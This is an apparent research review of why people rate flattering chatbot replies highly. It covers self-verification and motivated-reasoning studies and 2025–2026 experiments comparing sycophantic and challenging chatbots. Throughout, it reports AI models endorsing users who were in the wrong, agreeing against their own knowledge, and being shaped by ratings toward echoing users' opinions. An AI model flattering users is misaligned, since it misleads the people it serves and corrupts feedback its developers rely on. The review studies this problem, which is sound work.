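García-Arch and colleagues studied how feedback changes people's opinions of themselves. In the first of their four experiments, 36 students recorded descriptions of their own personalities. The next day the students said whether each of a series of adjectives described them, then did the rating task explained earlier, with 40 traits and a scale from 1 to 8. A computer program generated the scores they saw, which supposedly came from three people who had heard their recording.

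Suppose a woman who says she isn't sociable rates herself 2 and gets a 4 from her listeners, while a woman who says she is sociable rates herself 6 and gets an 8. The feedback is positive for both, but it fits only the second woman's view of herself. García-Arch and colleagues' first experiment showed how the usual overlap between positive feedback and feedback that fits could hide their separate effects. They then changed the task to separate the two and found that fit mattered more.

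The researchers excluded anyone who scored above 19 on a depression questionnaire, which removed one person from the first experiment. The results, which come from a laboratory in Barcelona independent of Swann's, suggest that fit matters to people without marked depression too. *Self-Verifying Depression in Retrospect* (Hart, Cease and colleagues, 2023) adds evidence from two preregistered studies, in which more depressed people reconstructed their past in ways that made them seem more depressed. But neither team asked people which feedback they preferred.

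### What confident and self-doubting authors should choose

If these findings apply to AI replies, the wording of the rating question should matter most for people who doubt themselves. A self-doubting writer should usually choose the reply that praises her story if she is asked which one she enjoyed more. She should be more likely to choose the critical reply if she is asked which is more accurate, especially if she has time to think. A confident writer would tend to choose the praise either way, because she enjoys it and believes it.

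Since most people have positive self-views, asking about accuracy may reduce flattery less than developers hope. As a rough illustration, if 70% of author-raters chose as Giesler and colleagues' high self-esteem participants did, and 30% as their low self-esteem participants did, about 63% of all choices would go to the favorable reply. Real figures would differ, partly because Giesler and colleagues recruited only people at the extremes of self-esteem.

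Raters who reject praise can add errors of their own to the data. A self-doubting writer with a good story would reward undeserved criticism, just as a confident writer with a weak one would reward flattery. These errors might partly cancel out in the overall amount of praise, but the reward model would still learn something false about each story. Writers also often reveal their opinions of their work in their prompts. If those who say "I think this is terrible" tend to choose critical replies, and those who say "I'm really proud of this" tend to choose praise, a model could learn to repeat whatever opinion the user expresses.

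An experiment could test for self-verification by asking writers what they think of their stories before showing them any replies. It would need both good and weak stories, including good ones that their writers think are bad. The researchers could then vary the question they ask and the time writers have to answer. If self-verification affects their choices, writers who doubt their good stories should choose the critical reply more often when they have time to think.

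How specific the praise is may also matter. Ashokkumar and Swann describe research by Kille and colleagues on compliments from romantic partners. When people with low self-esteem thought about a compliment concretely, as a comment on something specific they had done, they enjoyed it as much as people with high self-esteem did. Thinking about its broader meaning made it conflict with their view of themselves. A self-doubting writer might therefore reject a reply that calls her a gifted novelist but choose one that praises a single line of dialogue, even if that line is no better than the rest.

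## Experiments on how people discount unwelcome feedback

When a chatbot tells a confident writer that the two brothers in her story talk exactly alike, she is more likely to decide that it skimmed the story, or that it doesn't know how people talk where she grew up, than to think she dislikes the reply because it hurts. She then marks the critical reply as the worse one and believes she has judged its quality.

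Kunda (1990), in *The case for motivated reasoning*, argues that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want, but only when they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. If so, vague criticism should be the easiest to reject. A writer can dismiss "the dialogue feels flat" as a matter of taste, but she will have more trouble dismissing a list of six lines that either of two characters could have spoken.

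### Checking bad news more carefully

Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied where such justifications come from in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). They told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Ditto and Lopez told some of them that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed color, so the same result was good news for one group and bad news for the other. The people hoping for green waited much longer before accepting the result, according to the psychologist Dan Gilbert's account in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*.

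People with the bad result were also more likely to test themselves again. They listed more irregularities in their recent lives that might have skewed the result, and they rated the test as less accurate.

A writer could treat a critical reply in much the same way. She might reread it for mistakes, remember that she pasted in only half the story, and conclude that the chatbot is a poor judge of fiction. A reply that praises the story also makes claims she could check, such as that the dialogue sounds natural, but she has no reason to want them to be false. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich says that people ask "Can I believe this?" about welcome claims and "Must I believe this?" about unwelcome ones. A long list of faults probably contains at least one error, and a reader who is searching for errors is likely to find it. Raters could therefore score thorough criticism lower than brief criticism,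 even if most of its points are right.

Ditto and Lopez found that people also check unwelcome conclusions more carefully when judging somebody else. Participants evaluated a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, most of it damning, and could stop whenever they had made up their minds. Those who liked the student kept turning over cards to look for favorable information, while those who disliked him soon stopped, as Decision Science News reports. A third-party rater who comes to like the writer while reading her message might similarly look for errors in the criticism she receives.

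Selective memory can also weaken the effect of criticism. *Mnemic Neglect* reviews experiments in which people remembered less of the unfavorable information about important traits when it concerned them than when it concerned someone else. This probably matters little for a rater who chooses right after reading both replies, but it could matter more for ratings collected later, since memory of bad news about oneself can fade within a month.

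The saliva test has a weakness as evidence of self-enhancement. Most participants probably felt healthy and had never heard of the deficiency, so a bad result would have surprised them, and repeating a test after a surprising result is sensible. To find out whether people discount bad news too much, researchers need to know what those people believed beforehand and how reliable the news was.

### How much bad news should change a belief

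Economists have run experiments that measure both by comparing people's answers with Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief.

Suppose a writer thinks there is a 60% chance that her story belongs in the better half of the entries to a competition. A reader whose verdicts are right 75% of the time tells her that it belongs in the worse half. Out of 100 stories with the same 60% chance, 60 belong in the better half, and the reader will wrongly place 15 of them in the worse half. The other 40 belong in the worse half, and the reader will rightly place 30 of them there. Of the 45 stories the reader places in the worse half, 15 belong in the better half, so the writer should now think there is a 33% chance that hers does.

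The same calculation is simpler with odds. A 60% chance means odds of 1.5 to 1 that the story is good. The reader is three times as likely to condemn a bad story as a good one, so a negative verdict divides the odds by 3, giving 0.5 to 1, or a 33% chance. A positive verdict from an equally reliable reader multiplies the odds by 3.

To give bad news half its proper weight, the writer would divide by the square root of 3, about 1.73, instead of by 3. The table shows how her belief would change over two negative and two positive verdicts if she gave the positive ones full weight.

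| Verdict received | Belief under Bayes' rule | Belief with bad news at half weight |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 60% | 60% |
| Negative | 33% | 46% |
| Positive | 60% | 72% |
| Negative | 33% | 60% |
| Positive | 60% | 82% |

The praise and criticism should cancel out and leave the person as confident as she was at the start. Instead she becomes much more confident. She would probably still feel that she takes criticism well, because she lowers her opinion of herself each time she receives it.

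Underweighting bad news changes a rating only if the writer was fairly close to changing her mind. Suppose she sees a single critical verdict and gives it a thumbs-up if she thinks it is more likely right than wrong. Under Bayes' rule, she will give a thumbs-up if her initial confidence was below 75%. If she gives bad news half its weight, that cutoff falls to about 63%. The bias therefore changes the ratings of writers who start between 63% and 75%. Those who start above 75% would give a thumbs-down even without the bias.

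### Beliefs about intelligence and looks

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, tested how people update their beliefs about their own intelligence and looks. Participants estimated their rank in a group of ten, then learned whether they ranked above or below another member chosen at random. After good news, their new estimates were fairly close to what Bayes' rule would give. After bad news, they didn't properly account for the strength of the evidence, and they became reluctant to learn more. When the ranking had nothing to do with them personally, good and bad news had similar effects.

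Participants' reactions to bad news were also much less predictable than their reactions to good news. If writers react to criticism the same way, their ratings of critical replies will be noisier as well as lower. A developer might then need more ratings to learn which criticism is useful than which praise people enjoy.

In *Managing Self-Confidence* (2022), Möbius, Niederle and colleagues used a setup close to the example above. Students took an intelligence quiz and estimated the chance that they had scored in the top half. They then received a series of messages about whether they had, knowing that each message was right 75% of the time. They gave positive messages substantially more weight than negative ones. They also changed their beliefs too little in response to both kinds, a tendency known as conservatism. Both biases were much weaker in a version of the experiment that didn't involve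 the students' egos.

Conservatism, the tendency to react too little to any evidence, is easy to mistake for self-enhancement. Suppose a writer is 60% confident in her work, and gives good news half its proper weight and bad news a quarter. A negative verdict should lower her confidence to 33%, but lowers it only to 53%. Much of that shortfall is conservatism, which also makes her too slow to believe praise. A positive verdict should raise her confidence to 82%, but raises it only to 72%. A researcher who saw only that writers barely react to criticism could not tell how much self-enhancement contributed.

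Both research teams paid participants for accurate estimates, so the biases appeared even though they cost people money. But the participants reported only what they believed about themselves. They couldn't mark a message as unhelpful or choose a nicer one, as raters can, so a rater's dislike of bad news may affect her ratings more than it affects her beliefs.

### Experiments that found no bias toward good news

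Other researchers have not found this asymmetry. Buser, Gerhards and van der Weele (2018), in *Responsiveness to feedback as a personal trait*, gave participants repeated feedback on their relative performance in a series of cognitive tests. On average, participants changed their beliefs too little but gave good and bad news about the same weight.

Deffuant, Roubin and colleagues (2024), in *A newly detected bias in self-evaluation*, found that the way feedback is expressed can reverse the asymmetry. They asked 1,509 people in France to estimate how much of three images was colored. Four times, participants then received what they took to be their standing among 100 other people and predicted their standing in a new group of 100. The feedback was fake and placed each person about 13 points above or below their latest prediction, twice in each direction. Each new prediction had to fall between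 the previous one and the feedback, so the researchers could measure how much of the gap the person closed.

Some participants received a rank, where 1 was the best, and others received a score, where 100 was the best. Both contain the same information, since a rank is based on how many people did better and a score on how many did worse. But people who received ranks reacted more strongly to good news, while people who received scores reacted more strongly to bad news.

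In an earlier experiment discussed by Deffuant and colleagues, people who received scores also gave bad news more weight. The researchers who ran it suggested that people learning a task pay more attention to bad news because it is more useful. That doesn't explain the French result, because participants had already finished the task and couldn't improve, and those who received ranks gave good news more weight. Deffuant and colleagues tentatively suggest that a score feels like a possession, so a drop feels like a loss.

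The reported "effect size" of 7.86 for the difference between ranks and scores would be enormous by the usual standard, but it is the difference divided by the uncertainty in the average, not by how much individuals varied. It therefore shows that the reversal is very unlikely to be a fluke, but not that it is large. The analysis also covers only the 540 participants who rated their trust in the feedback at 7 or more out of 10. Another 828 rated it at 6 or less, so a majority had some doubt that the feedback was real.

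Chatbots often give scores when people ask for an opinion on their work. If the result carries over, a writer who expects 8 out of 10 and gets 6 might take the criticism more seriously than one who learns that most other entries were better than hers. This is a guess, because nobody in the experiment rated the feedback itself. A writer could also take a low score seriously and still resent it.

Deffuant and colleagues were mainly interested in another pattern, in which people who thought they had done well reacted less to feedback, whether good or bad. Among participants who trusted the feedback, someone who expected a score of 80 closed a smaller share of the gap between their estimate and the feedback than someone who expected 30, by about 6.5 percentage points over the first three rounds.

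This alone can make people slightly overconfident. Suppose someone predicts 60, receives a 73 and raises her prediction by 40% of the gap, or 5.2 points, to 65.2. She then receives a score 13 points below her new prediction. Because she now thinks a little better of herself, she lowers her prediction by only about 39% of the gap, to just above 60. In the experiment, this effect was about 1% of the 13-point gap, or about a tenth of a point, so it hardly matters for ratings. The underlying pattern may matter more, because it suggests that confident writers will be harder to persuade than doubtful ones even if they aren't protecting their self-image.

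Given these experiments, it is unsafe to assume that author-raters always give criticism less weight than praise. Eil and Rao's participants were learning about their looks and intelligence, which most people care about more than their ability to estimate a colored area. But this difference can't fully explain the mixed results, because people also seem to care about how they do on cognitive tests, and Buser and colleagues found no asymmetry on those.

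### Criticism of the work and of the writer

A reply can describe the same fault as a problem with the story or with its author. It could say that the two brothers in the story use the same phrases and suggest giving the younger one shorter sentences, or it could say, "You don't have an ear for dialogue."

Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, combined 607 results from studies that compared people who received feedback on a task with people who didn't. Feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, but in over a third of cases it made performance worse. Whether the feedback was positive or negative did not explain the difference.

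Kluger and DeNisi's theory is that feedback shifts people's attention, whether to the details of the task, to how hard they are trying, or to themselves. The results suggested that feedback becomes less effective as attention moves toward the self. The average effect was 0.08 when the situation posed a serious threat to self-esteem, compared with 0.47 when it posed little threat. Their later article, *Feedback Interventions* (1998), describes feedback as a double-edged sword. They reason that people who are thinking about themselves have fewer mental resources left for the task.

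Praise can also draw attention to the self. In the 1996 analysis, feedback that included praise had an average effect of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for feedback that didn't. The reply a writer enjoys most could therefore be among the least useful for revising. Feedback from a computer had an average effect of 0.41, compared with 0.23 for feedback from other sources, possibly because a machine's opinion felt less like a social judgment. The computers in those studies did not discuss people's fiction with them, so a modern chatbot may have less of this advantage.

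These studies measured how well people performed, not whether they accepted the feedback or liked it. They support the prediction that raters will reject criticism of themselves more than criticism of their work only if focusing on oneself, which interferes with a task, also gives people more reason to defend themselves. This is plausible, because a writer told "You don't have an ear for dialogue" has reason to worry about every future story, while a writer told about a repeated phrase can fix it in ten minutes.

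The writer could also have a good reason to reject the personal criticism, because one short story is weaker evidence about its author's talent than about its own dialogue. A fair test would therefore also show both versions of the criticism to strangers. If strangers mark down the personal version as much as writers do, it is probably just a worse reply. If writers mark it down more, their self-image may be involved.

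### Rejecting criticism without vanity

People can also distrust a critic simply because they believe their own view is right. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed this with a mathematical model of newspapers in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). A reader who doesn't know how good a newspaper is will reasonably think better of it when its reports match what she already believes, because an accurate newspaper should usually agree with beliefs that are probably true. A newspaper that wants a reputation for quality therefore has a reason to slant its reports toward its readers' opinions.

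The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. Suppose the writer is 80% sure that her dialogue works. She thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be a good judge, which is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, which is right half the time. There is an 8% chance that the dialogue works and a good judge mistakenly criticizes it, and an 18% chance that the dialogue fails and a good judge correctly criticizes it. A good judge would therefore criticize the dialogue 26% of the time, while a guesser would criticize it 50% of the time.

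Criticism is therefore about twice as likely to come from a guesser as from a good judge. After reading it, the writer should lower her estimate that the chatbot is a good judge from 50% to 34%. If it had praised the dialogue, she should have raised the estimate to 60%. She should also become less confident that her dialogue is good, but only from 80% to 63%. She still thinks the criticism is more likely wrong than right, so she can honestly give the criticism a low rating. If the dialogue is bad, her rating rewards flattery even though she didn't give it out of vanity.

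Honest disagreement can also make people check criticism more closely. When people evaluated arguments about public issues in Edwards and Smith (1996), they spent longer on those that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. Extra checking is reasonable when a claim contradicts a lot of good evidence, but it becomes a problem if it leads people to count every flaw in opposing arguments while missing equally serious flaws in arguments for their own side.

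The saliva test can't distinguish honest belief from self-enhancement, because people had reason to believe they were healthy and also wanted to be. The experiments on intelligence distinguish them better, because Möbius and colleagues told students exactly how reliable the messages were. The students didn't have to judge a message's reliability by whether they agreed with it. Even when reliability is unknown, Gentzkow and Shapiro's reasoning doesn't by itself imply that people will give good news more weight than bad. In the example above, criticism lowers the writer's odds by the same factor as praise would raise them.

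Eil and Rao provide the most direct evidence against honest belief as a full explanation. They found that people gave more weight to good news, but that whether news agreed with what people already thought had no effect by itself. Self-verification predicts that agreement should matter, so this result is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which self-doubting people found criticism more accurate. The results may differ because Eil and Rao gave people facts about their rank, while the earlier experiments gave them another person's opinion, which is easier to doubt.

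Researchers could distinguish self-enhancement from doubt about a chatbot's judgment by telling writers how reliable the chatbot is. For instance, they could show that its verdicts on 200 earlier stories matched those of experienced editors 75% of the time. A writer who rejected the criticism because she doubted the chatbot's judgment should then become more willing to accept it. If she and a stranger started with the same opinion of the story, they should now choose the critical reply about equally often. If she still chose it less often than the stranger, self-enhancement would be the more likely explanation.

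As another test, the researchers could get one character's name wrong in both the praising and the critical reply, and count how often raters notice. Confident writers should catch the mistake more often in the critical reply, whether people check what contradicts their beliefs or what they don't want to hear. The predictions differ for self-doubting writers, who should catch it more often in the praise if people check what contradicts their beliefs, but more often in the criticism, even though they agree with it, if people check what they don't want to hear.

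## Experiments in which users rate flattering chatbots

Since 2025, several research teams have had people talk to a chatbot that flatters or challenges them, then asked what they thought of it. The answers resemble the ratings that developers collect, so these studies test more directly than older experiments whether users reward flattery. The reasons for the ratings are harder to establish.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

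Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about quarrels. They began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but eleven leading AI models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

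The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels adapted from the forum, without knowing how its members had voted. Each participant read one reply that either endorsed what the person had done or said it was wrong. The 800 people in study 3 each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it live, over eight turns, with a chatbot that either endorsed their behavior or disapproved of it.

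The table shows how the sycophantic version changed people's answers, compared with the critical version.

| Answer | Study 2a (imagined quarrel) | Study 2b (imagined quarrel) | Study 3 (own quarrel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they felt in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Quality of the reply | +9% | +15% | +9% |

In studies 2a and 3, people who received the sycophantic version also trusted the chatbot 6 to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions.

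The difference in rated quality is modest. In study 3 it was a little under half a point on a seven-point scale, and the critical chatbot still averaged about 5. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who used the sycophantic chatbot would give the higher rating roughly 59% of the time. That bias would be hard to notice in any one person's ratings, but a reward model could still learn it.

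The sycophantic version gained no more when people discussed their own behavior than when they imagined somebody else's, as it should have if self-image were the main cause. But the comparison is rough. Outsiders had condemned the behavior in the imagined quarrels, so there was more for the critical replies to condemn. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the article, explains that for the live chats the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, partly to avoid distressing anyone. A mild reproach about a minor quarrel may not threaten anyone's self-image much.

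In studies 2a and 2b, imagining a quarrel was enough to make people rate the sycophantic reply higher. This result is relevant to third-party raters who are asked to imagine being the user, as InstructGPT's contractors were. Developers who want raters to be as detached as strangers should probably not ask them to put themselves in the user's place.

Honest disagreement with the critical reply could explain part of this result, since people who imagine a quarrel from one side may conclude that they were right. But the critical reply seems to have persuaded many of its readers. In study 2a, they rated how right they were at about 3.3 out of 7 on average, below the midpoint of the scale, while readers of the sycophantic reply averaged about 5.3. Each group leaned toward the view in the reply it had read, yet readers still rated the critical reply lower for quality. Honest disagreement alone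 doesn't explain that lower rating very well, though the average may hide a minority who rejected the criticism and rated the reply very low.

A different weakness of Study 3 is that nobody knows who was right in the 800 private conflicts, so some of the endorsement was probably warranted. Studies 2a and 2b compare a wrong endorsement with a justified correction, as a mixed pair does, but the behavior discussed was not the participant's own. None of the three experiments therefore had participants rate responses to a mistake they were known to have made.

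### What the comparison leaves out

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral reply because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. Participants may therefore have been drawn to the endorsement, put off by the disapproval, or both. When a rater compares an endorsing reply with a disapproving one, either motive leads to the same preference label. The remedy might differ, however. A developer could soften criticism if it hurts people, but softening would do little if they simply want to hear that they were right.

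The researchers also tested whether sycophancy raised some people's ratings of the replies more than others'. They found no significant differences by demographics, personality, attitudes to AI or the other factors they tested, and concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible.

This finding barely tests self-verification's prediction that people who think badly of their own behavior will be less keen on endorsement. Cheng and colleagues do not name self-esteem among the traits in the article. They do name agreeableness, but it is a poor guide to whether someone feels guilty about a particular quarrel. Participants did rate how far they had been in the right, but only after the chat, when the chatbot had already changed their answer.

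Differences between kinds of people are also much harder to detect than an overall effect. In study 3, sycophancy raised rated quality by an estimated 0.46 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2. Splitting the 800 participants into confident and self-doubting halves would have given a margin of error of about 0.4 for the difference between them. Sycophancy could have added 0.6 points among the confident and 0.3 among the self-doubting without the difference being statistically significant.

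### Separating agreement from tone

A chatbot that agrees with people usually sounds friendlier than one that corrects them, so users who rate the agreeable one higher may be rewarding its friendliness.

Study 2a varied endorsement and style independently. Both endorsing and critical replies came in a warm, human-like style, with informal language and expressions of emotion, and in a neutral, machine-like style. Endorsement raised rated quality and people's intention to return, while style made no significant difference to either. The only detectable effect of style was on trust in the adviser's integrity, which endorsement raised less when the reply was warm, and that result was close to the threshold for significance.

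A friendly tone is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A chatty, affectionate reply telling the writer that the two brothers in her dialogue sound alike would probably still lose some votes to one that praises the dialogue. However, the experiment didn't test every kind of kindness, and a reply can be tactful or tactless whether it sounds chatty or machine-like. Acknowledging what the writer was trying to do before naming the fault might help in a way that informal language does not.

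In Study 2b, Cheng and colleagues instead varied the supposed source, telling some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though the replies were identical and all came from AI. Participants rated the replies higher for quality and trusted them more when told a person had written them. Sycophancy affected their judgment of the quarrel about equally in both groups. Knowing that praise comes from an AI therefore doesn't seem to protect people from its influence.

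### An accurate chatbot that people liked less

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one version to put accuracy before agreement, one to be supportive and correct people only gently, and one to agree with the user even against its own knowledge. The fourth had no special instructions.

The researchers first measured how the versions behaved on published tests. In one, a simulated user repeatedly pushed the model toward a wrong answer. All four versions did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions, but their accuracy differed widely under this pressure. Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions with one version and rated it on five-point scales. The table gives each version's accuracy under pressure and its advantage over the accurate version in people's ratings, adjusted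 for their initial opinions and confidence.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Advantage in respect | Advantage in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 82% | – | – |
| Default | 60% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | 0.81 | 0.52 |

The accurate version came last on respect and satisfaction, and people trusted it about half a point less than the default. But neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the default. On these figures, a developer optimizing for satisfaction would have good reason to avoid the accurate version but little reason to make the default more sycophantic.

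There are two reasons for caution about that ceiling. First, the default version averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, which left little room for improvement, and only about 50 people used each version. Second, the default agreed with users' stated opinions between 72% and 80% of the time on three tests where 50% would be neutral, so the experiment compares a flattering chatbot with more flattering ones.

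The "accuracy" in the table also comes from the tests, not from the conversations that people rated. Participants discussed whether social media companies should moderate content more strictly, whether a four-day work week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. These questions have no correct answer, so participants were not rewarding false statements over true ones. They rated a chatbot that challenges opinions below chatbots that tend to endorse them.

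Tone is a serious alternative explanation. The accurate version had instructions to be "direct and respectful", but also to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short. The sycophantic versions had instructions to be warm. The accurate version trailed most on whether it had treated the participant's viewpoint respectfully, as one would expect if its tone was partly responsible for its lower ratings. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of agreement from that of style. Doing so would take two more versions, one that is warm but corrects people and one that is brisk but agrees with them.

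A conversation about plastic bags probably doesn't threaten a person's self-image much. Some people do think of their politics as part of who they are, but an argument about the length of the work week is much less personal than being told that one's story is bad. The result suggests that people can rate a chatbot lower for challenging them even when it isn't criticizing them personally. They might do so because they honestly believe in their position or because they dislike being contradicted.

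### Choosing among three chatbots

Preference data often comes from people choosing between replies, but each participant in the experiments described so far saw only one version. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a choice in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They asked 500 people to describe a personal situation on which they wanted advice. Each person then had a short conversation with each of three unlabeled chatbots, in random order. The sycophantic chatbot supported the person's views, the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned the person's reasoning.

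When users were asked which of the three chatbots they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The other 45.4% chose one of the two that hadn't flattered them. Neither the order of the conversations nor their topic made a detectable difference.

People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to give as reasons that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice. A developer who treated answers to "Which would you rather keep talking to?" as a measure of useful advice would misunderstand many of these people.

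Another of the team's experiments, with 391 people, helps explain the choice. Participants discussed their own situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot, then rated it on four kinds of support. The sycophantic chatbot's largest advantage, 0.73 standard deviations, was in esteem support (validation and recognition of a person's strengths). It led by 0.54 in emotional support and 0.39 in making people feel certain about what to do. The two chatbots differed by a negligible 0.07 in practical advice and new perspectives.

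That pattern fits self-enhancement well, since the chatbot's greatest advantage was in making people feel good about themselves. "It understood me best" fits self-verification at least as well, since people may feel understood by someone who sees them as they see themselves. The researchers would need to know which participants thought they were handling their situation badly to tell the two motives apart.

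Tone is a weaker explanation for the results in these experiments than in Naveed and Fain's. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three chatbots identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style. For the neutral chatbot, they also passed each reply through the model a second time to remove any remaining validation. Removing "that makes complete sense" from a reply makes it a little less warm, so the chatbots probably still differed somewhat in warmth.

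The neutral chatbot may also help explain why Naveed and Fain found no measurable gain from adding validation. Their default chatbot already validated users in 78% of its replies on a separate test. Ibrahim and colleagues had removed validation from their neutral chatbot, and adding it back made people feel better supported. Both results would follow if people want some validation but stop noticing more once they have plenty. The two teams used different models, topics and questions, so this is only one possible explanation.

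People don't necessarily expect to want esteem support from a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues asked another 228 people how important each kind of support would be from either someone close to them or an AI, and esteem support mattered much less to them when it came from the AI. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted in AI. But survey answers like these don't reliably predict which reply a person will choose after reading something nice about herself.

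### Learning more from the chatbot they liked less

Braden Hall and William Hart compared how much people liked a chatbot with how much they learned from it, in an experiment with 438 people published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. According to Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article on the experiment, participants picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its default behavior.

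People who talked to the validating chatbot found it more appealing, enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart interpret as a sign of greater mental effort. People liked the default chatbot about as much as the validating one and put similarly little effort into talking to it, which is further evidence that default chatbots are already agreeable.

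Participants may feel they have learned something when they haven't, and the experiment didn't test whether anyone handled the relationship better afterward. But the result matters for preference data because it suggests that users can recognize a benefit of being challenged without enjoying it. The writer might say that the critical reply taught her more about dialogue and still give the other one a thumbs-up. If developers recorded both judgments, they would at least know that the two differed.

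Other experiments found that people also act on criticism they don't much like. When Cheng and colleagues' participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Participants still rated the critical replies lower.

Hall and Hart's result also offers some support for the idea, suggested by Swann's experiments, that the wording of the rating question can change how highly people rate flattery. Asking people what they learned seems to favor the challenging chatbot, but asking about quality or trust favored the sycophantic one in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

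### Flattery that seems objective

Asking raters which reply is less biased might make preference data favor flattery even more. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on divisive political topics. Participants enjoyed sycophantic chatbots more than disagreeable ones and were more likely to choose them. They also considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

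*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,083 people talked about gun control with one of three versions of GPT-4o, or about cats and dogs as a control. One version validated their opinion, one questioned it, and one had no special instructions. The second experiment repeated the procedure with GPT-5 on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

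Similarly, participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal advice often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In study 2b, those who thought the adviser more objective were more strongly affected by its endorsement. It is hard to say which came first, because people convinced by a reply will naturally think it objective.

This is what the honest-belief explanation predicts. It also suggests that extra time to think, which helped the readers of Chan and Sengupta's leaflet, may not help chatbot users, because someone who thinks an assessment is objective sees no reason to correct for flattery.

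Comparing chatbots directly might make flattery easier to notice. In Rathje and colleagues' first experiment and all of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, each participant judged one chatbot without trying the alternative. Ibrahim and colleagues' 500 participants tried all three chatbots, and those who chose the challenging one praised its objectivity. Side-by-side comparisons may therefore give developers better information than thumbs-up buttons do, although most of the 500 still chose the sycophantic chatbot.

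In their third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of facts from those of validation. Some chatbots presented facts about the topic, while others only validated the participant or only disagreed, without giving any facts. One-sided facts were mainly responsible for making people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while validation was mainly responsible for their enjoyment. If people enjoyed sycophantic chatbots because they considered them correct, supporting facts should have pleased them at least as much as validation, so their belief that the chatbots were correct doesn't fully explain their enjoyment.

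The sycophantic chatbots also made people more likely to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is the most direct sign in these experiments that agreeing with people's opinions can affect their self-image. But people could feel cleverer after a conversation without liking it for that reason. To test whether that was the reason, researchers would need to check whether the people whose self-ratings rose most also gave the chatbot the highest marks.

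Ibrahim and colleagues looked for the same effect over a longer period and did not find it. In their largest experiment, they divided 1,364 people among the three chatbots and a group that used none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal decisions, chosen so that the user's plan would often be unwise. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one did not significantly raise people's ratings of themselves relative to the average person (0.06 standard deviations). Their ratings of themselves relative to people they knew were 0.11 standard deviations higher, but that difference could easily be chance.

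The boost may fade within hours, or political agreement may flatter people's intelligence in a way that personal advice does not. Whatever the reason, across sessions participants found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful and felt better after talking to it, so people can evidently keep liking a flattering chatbot without coming to think more highly of themselves.

### Feedback on the rater's own writing

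The most direct test of this bias would have people rate feedback on their own writing. Naveed and Fain came close to this in their second experiment, in which 198 people each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbors. Participants showed their drafts to one of the four versions of the chatbot, revised them over at least two rounds of feedback and submitted the results.

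The participants did not rate the feedback. They answered background questions at the start, and the experiment ended when they finished the second email. The lower marks for respect, satisfaction and trust come entirely from the policy discussions, so this research does not show that writers dislike accurate feedback on their work.

When revising their emails, people who used the accurate version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic version and 9 for each of the other two. Only the difference between the accurate and mildly sycophantic versions was significant. An AI grader that didn't know which version each person had used found small improvements in all four groups, of 0.24 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale, and no detectable difference between groups in the quality of the final emails. People who used the accurate version at least didn't ignore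 its feedback, as they might have if it had offended them.

This experiment's ratings might have revealed little about self-image anyway. A complaint about headphones has little bearing on anyone's pride, especially when the researchers supplied the story. Participants also knew that they would revise the draft, which tends to make people want accuracy. A better test would use writing that people had chosen to do and cared about.

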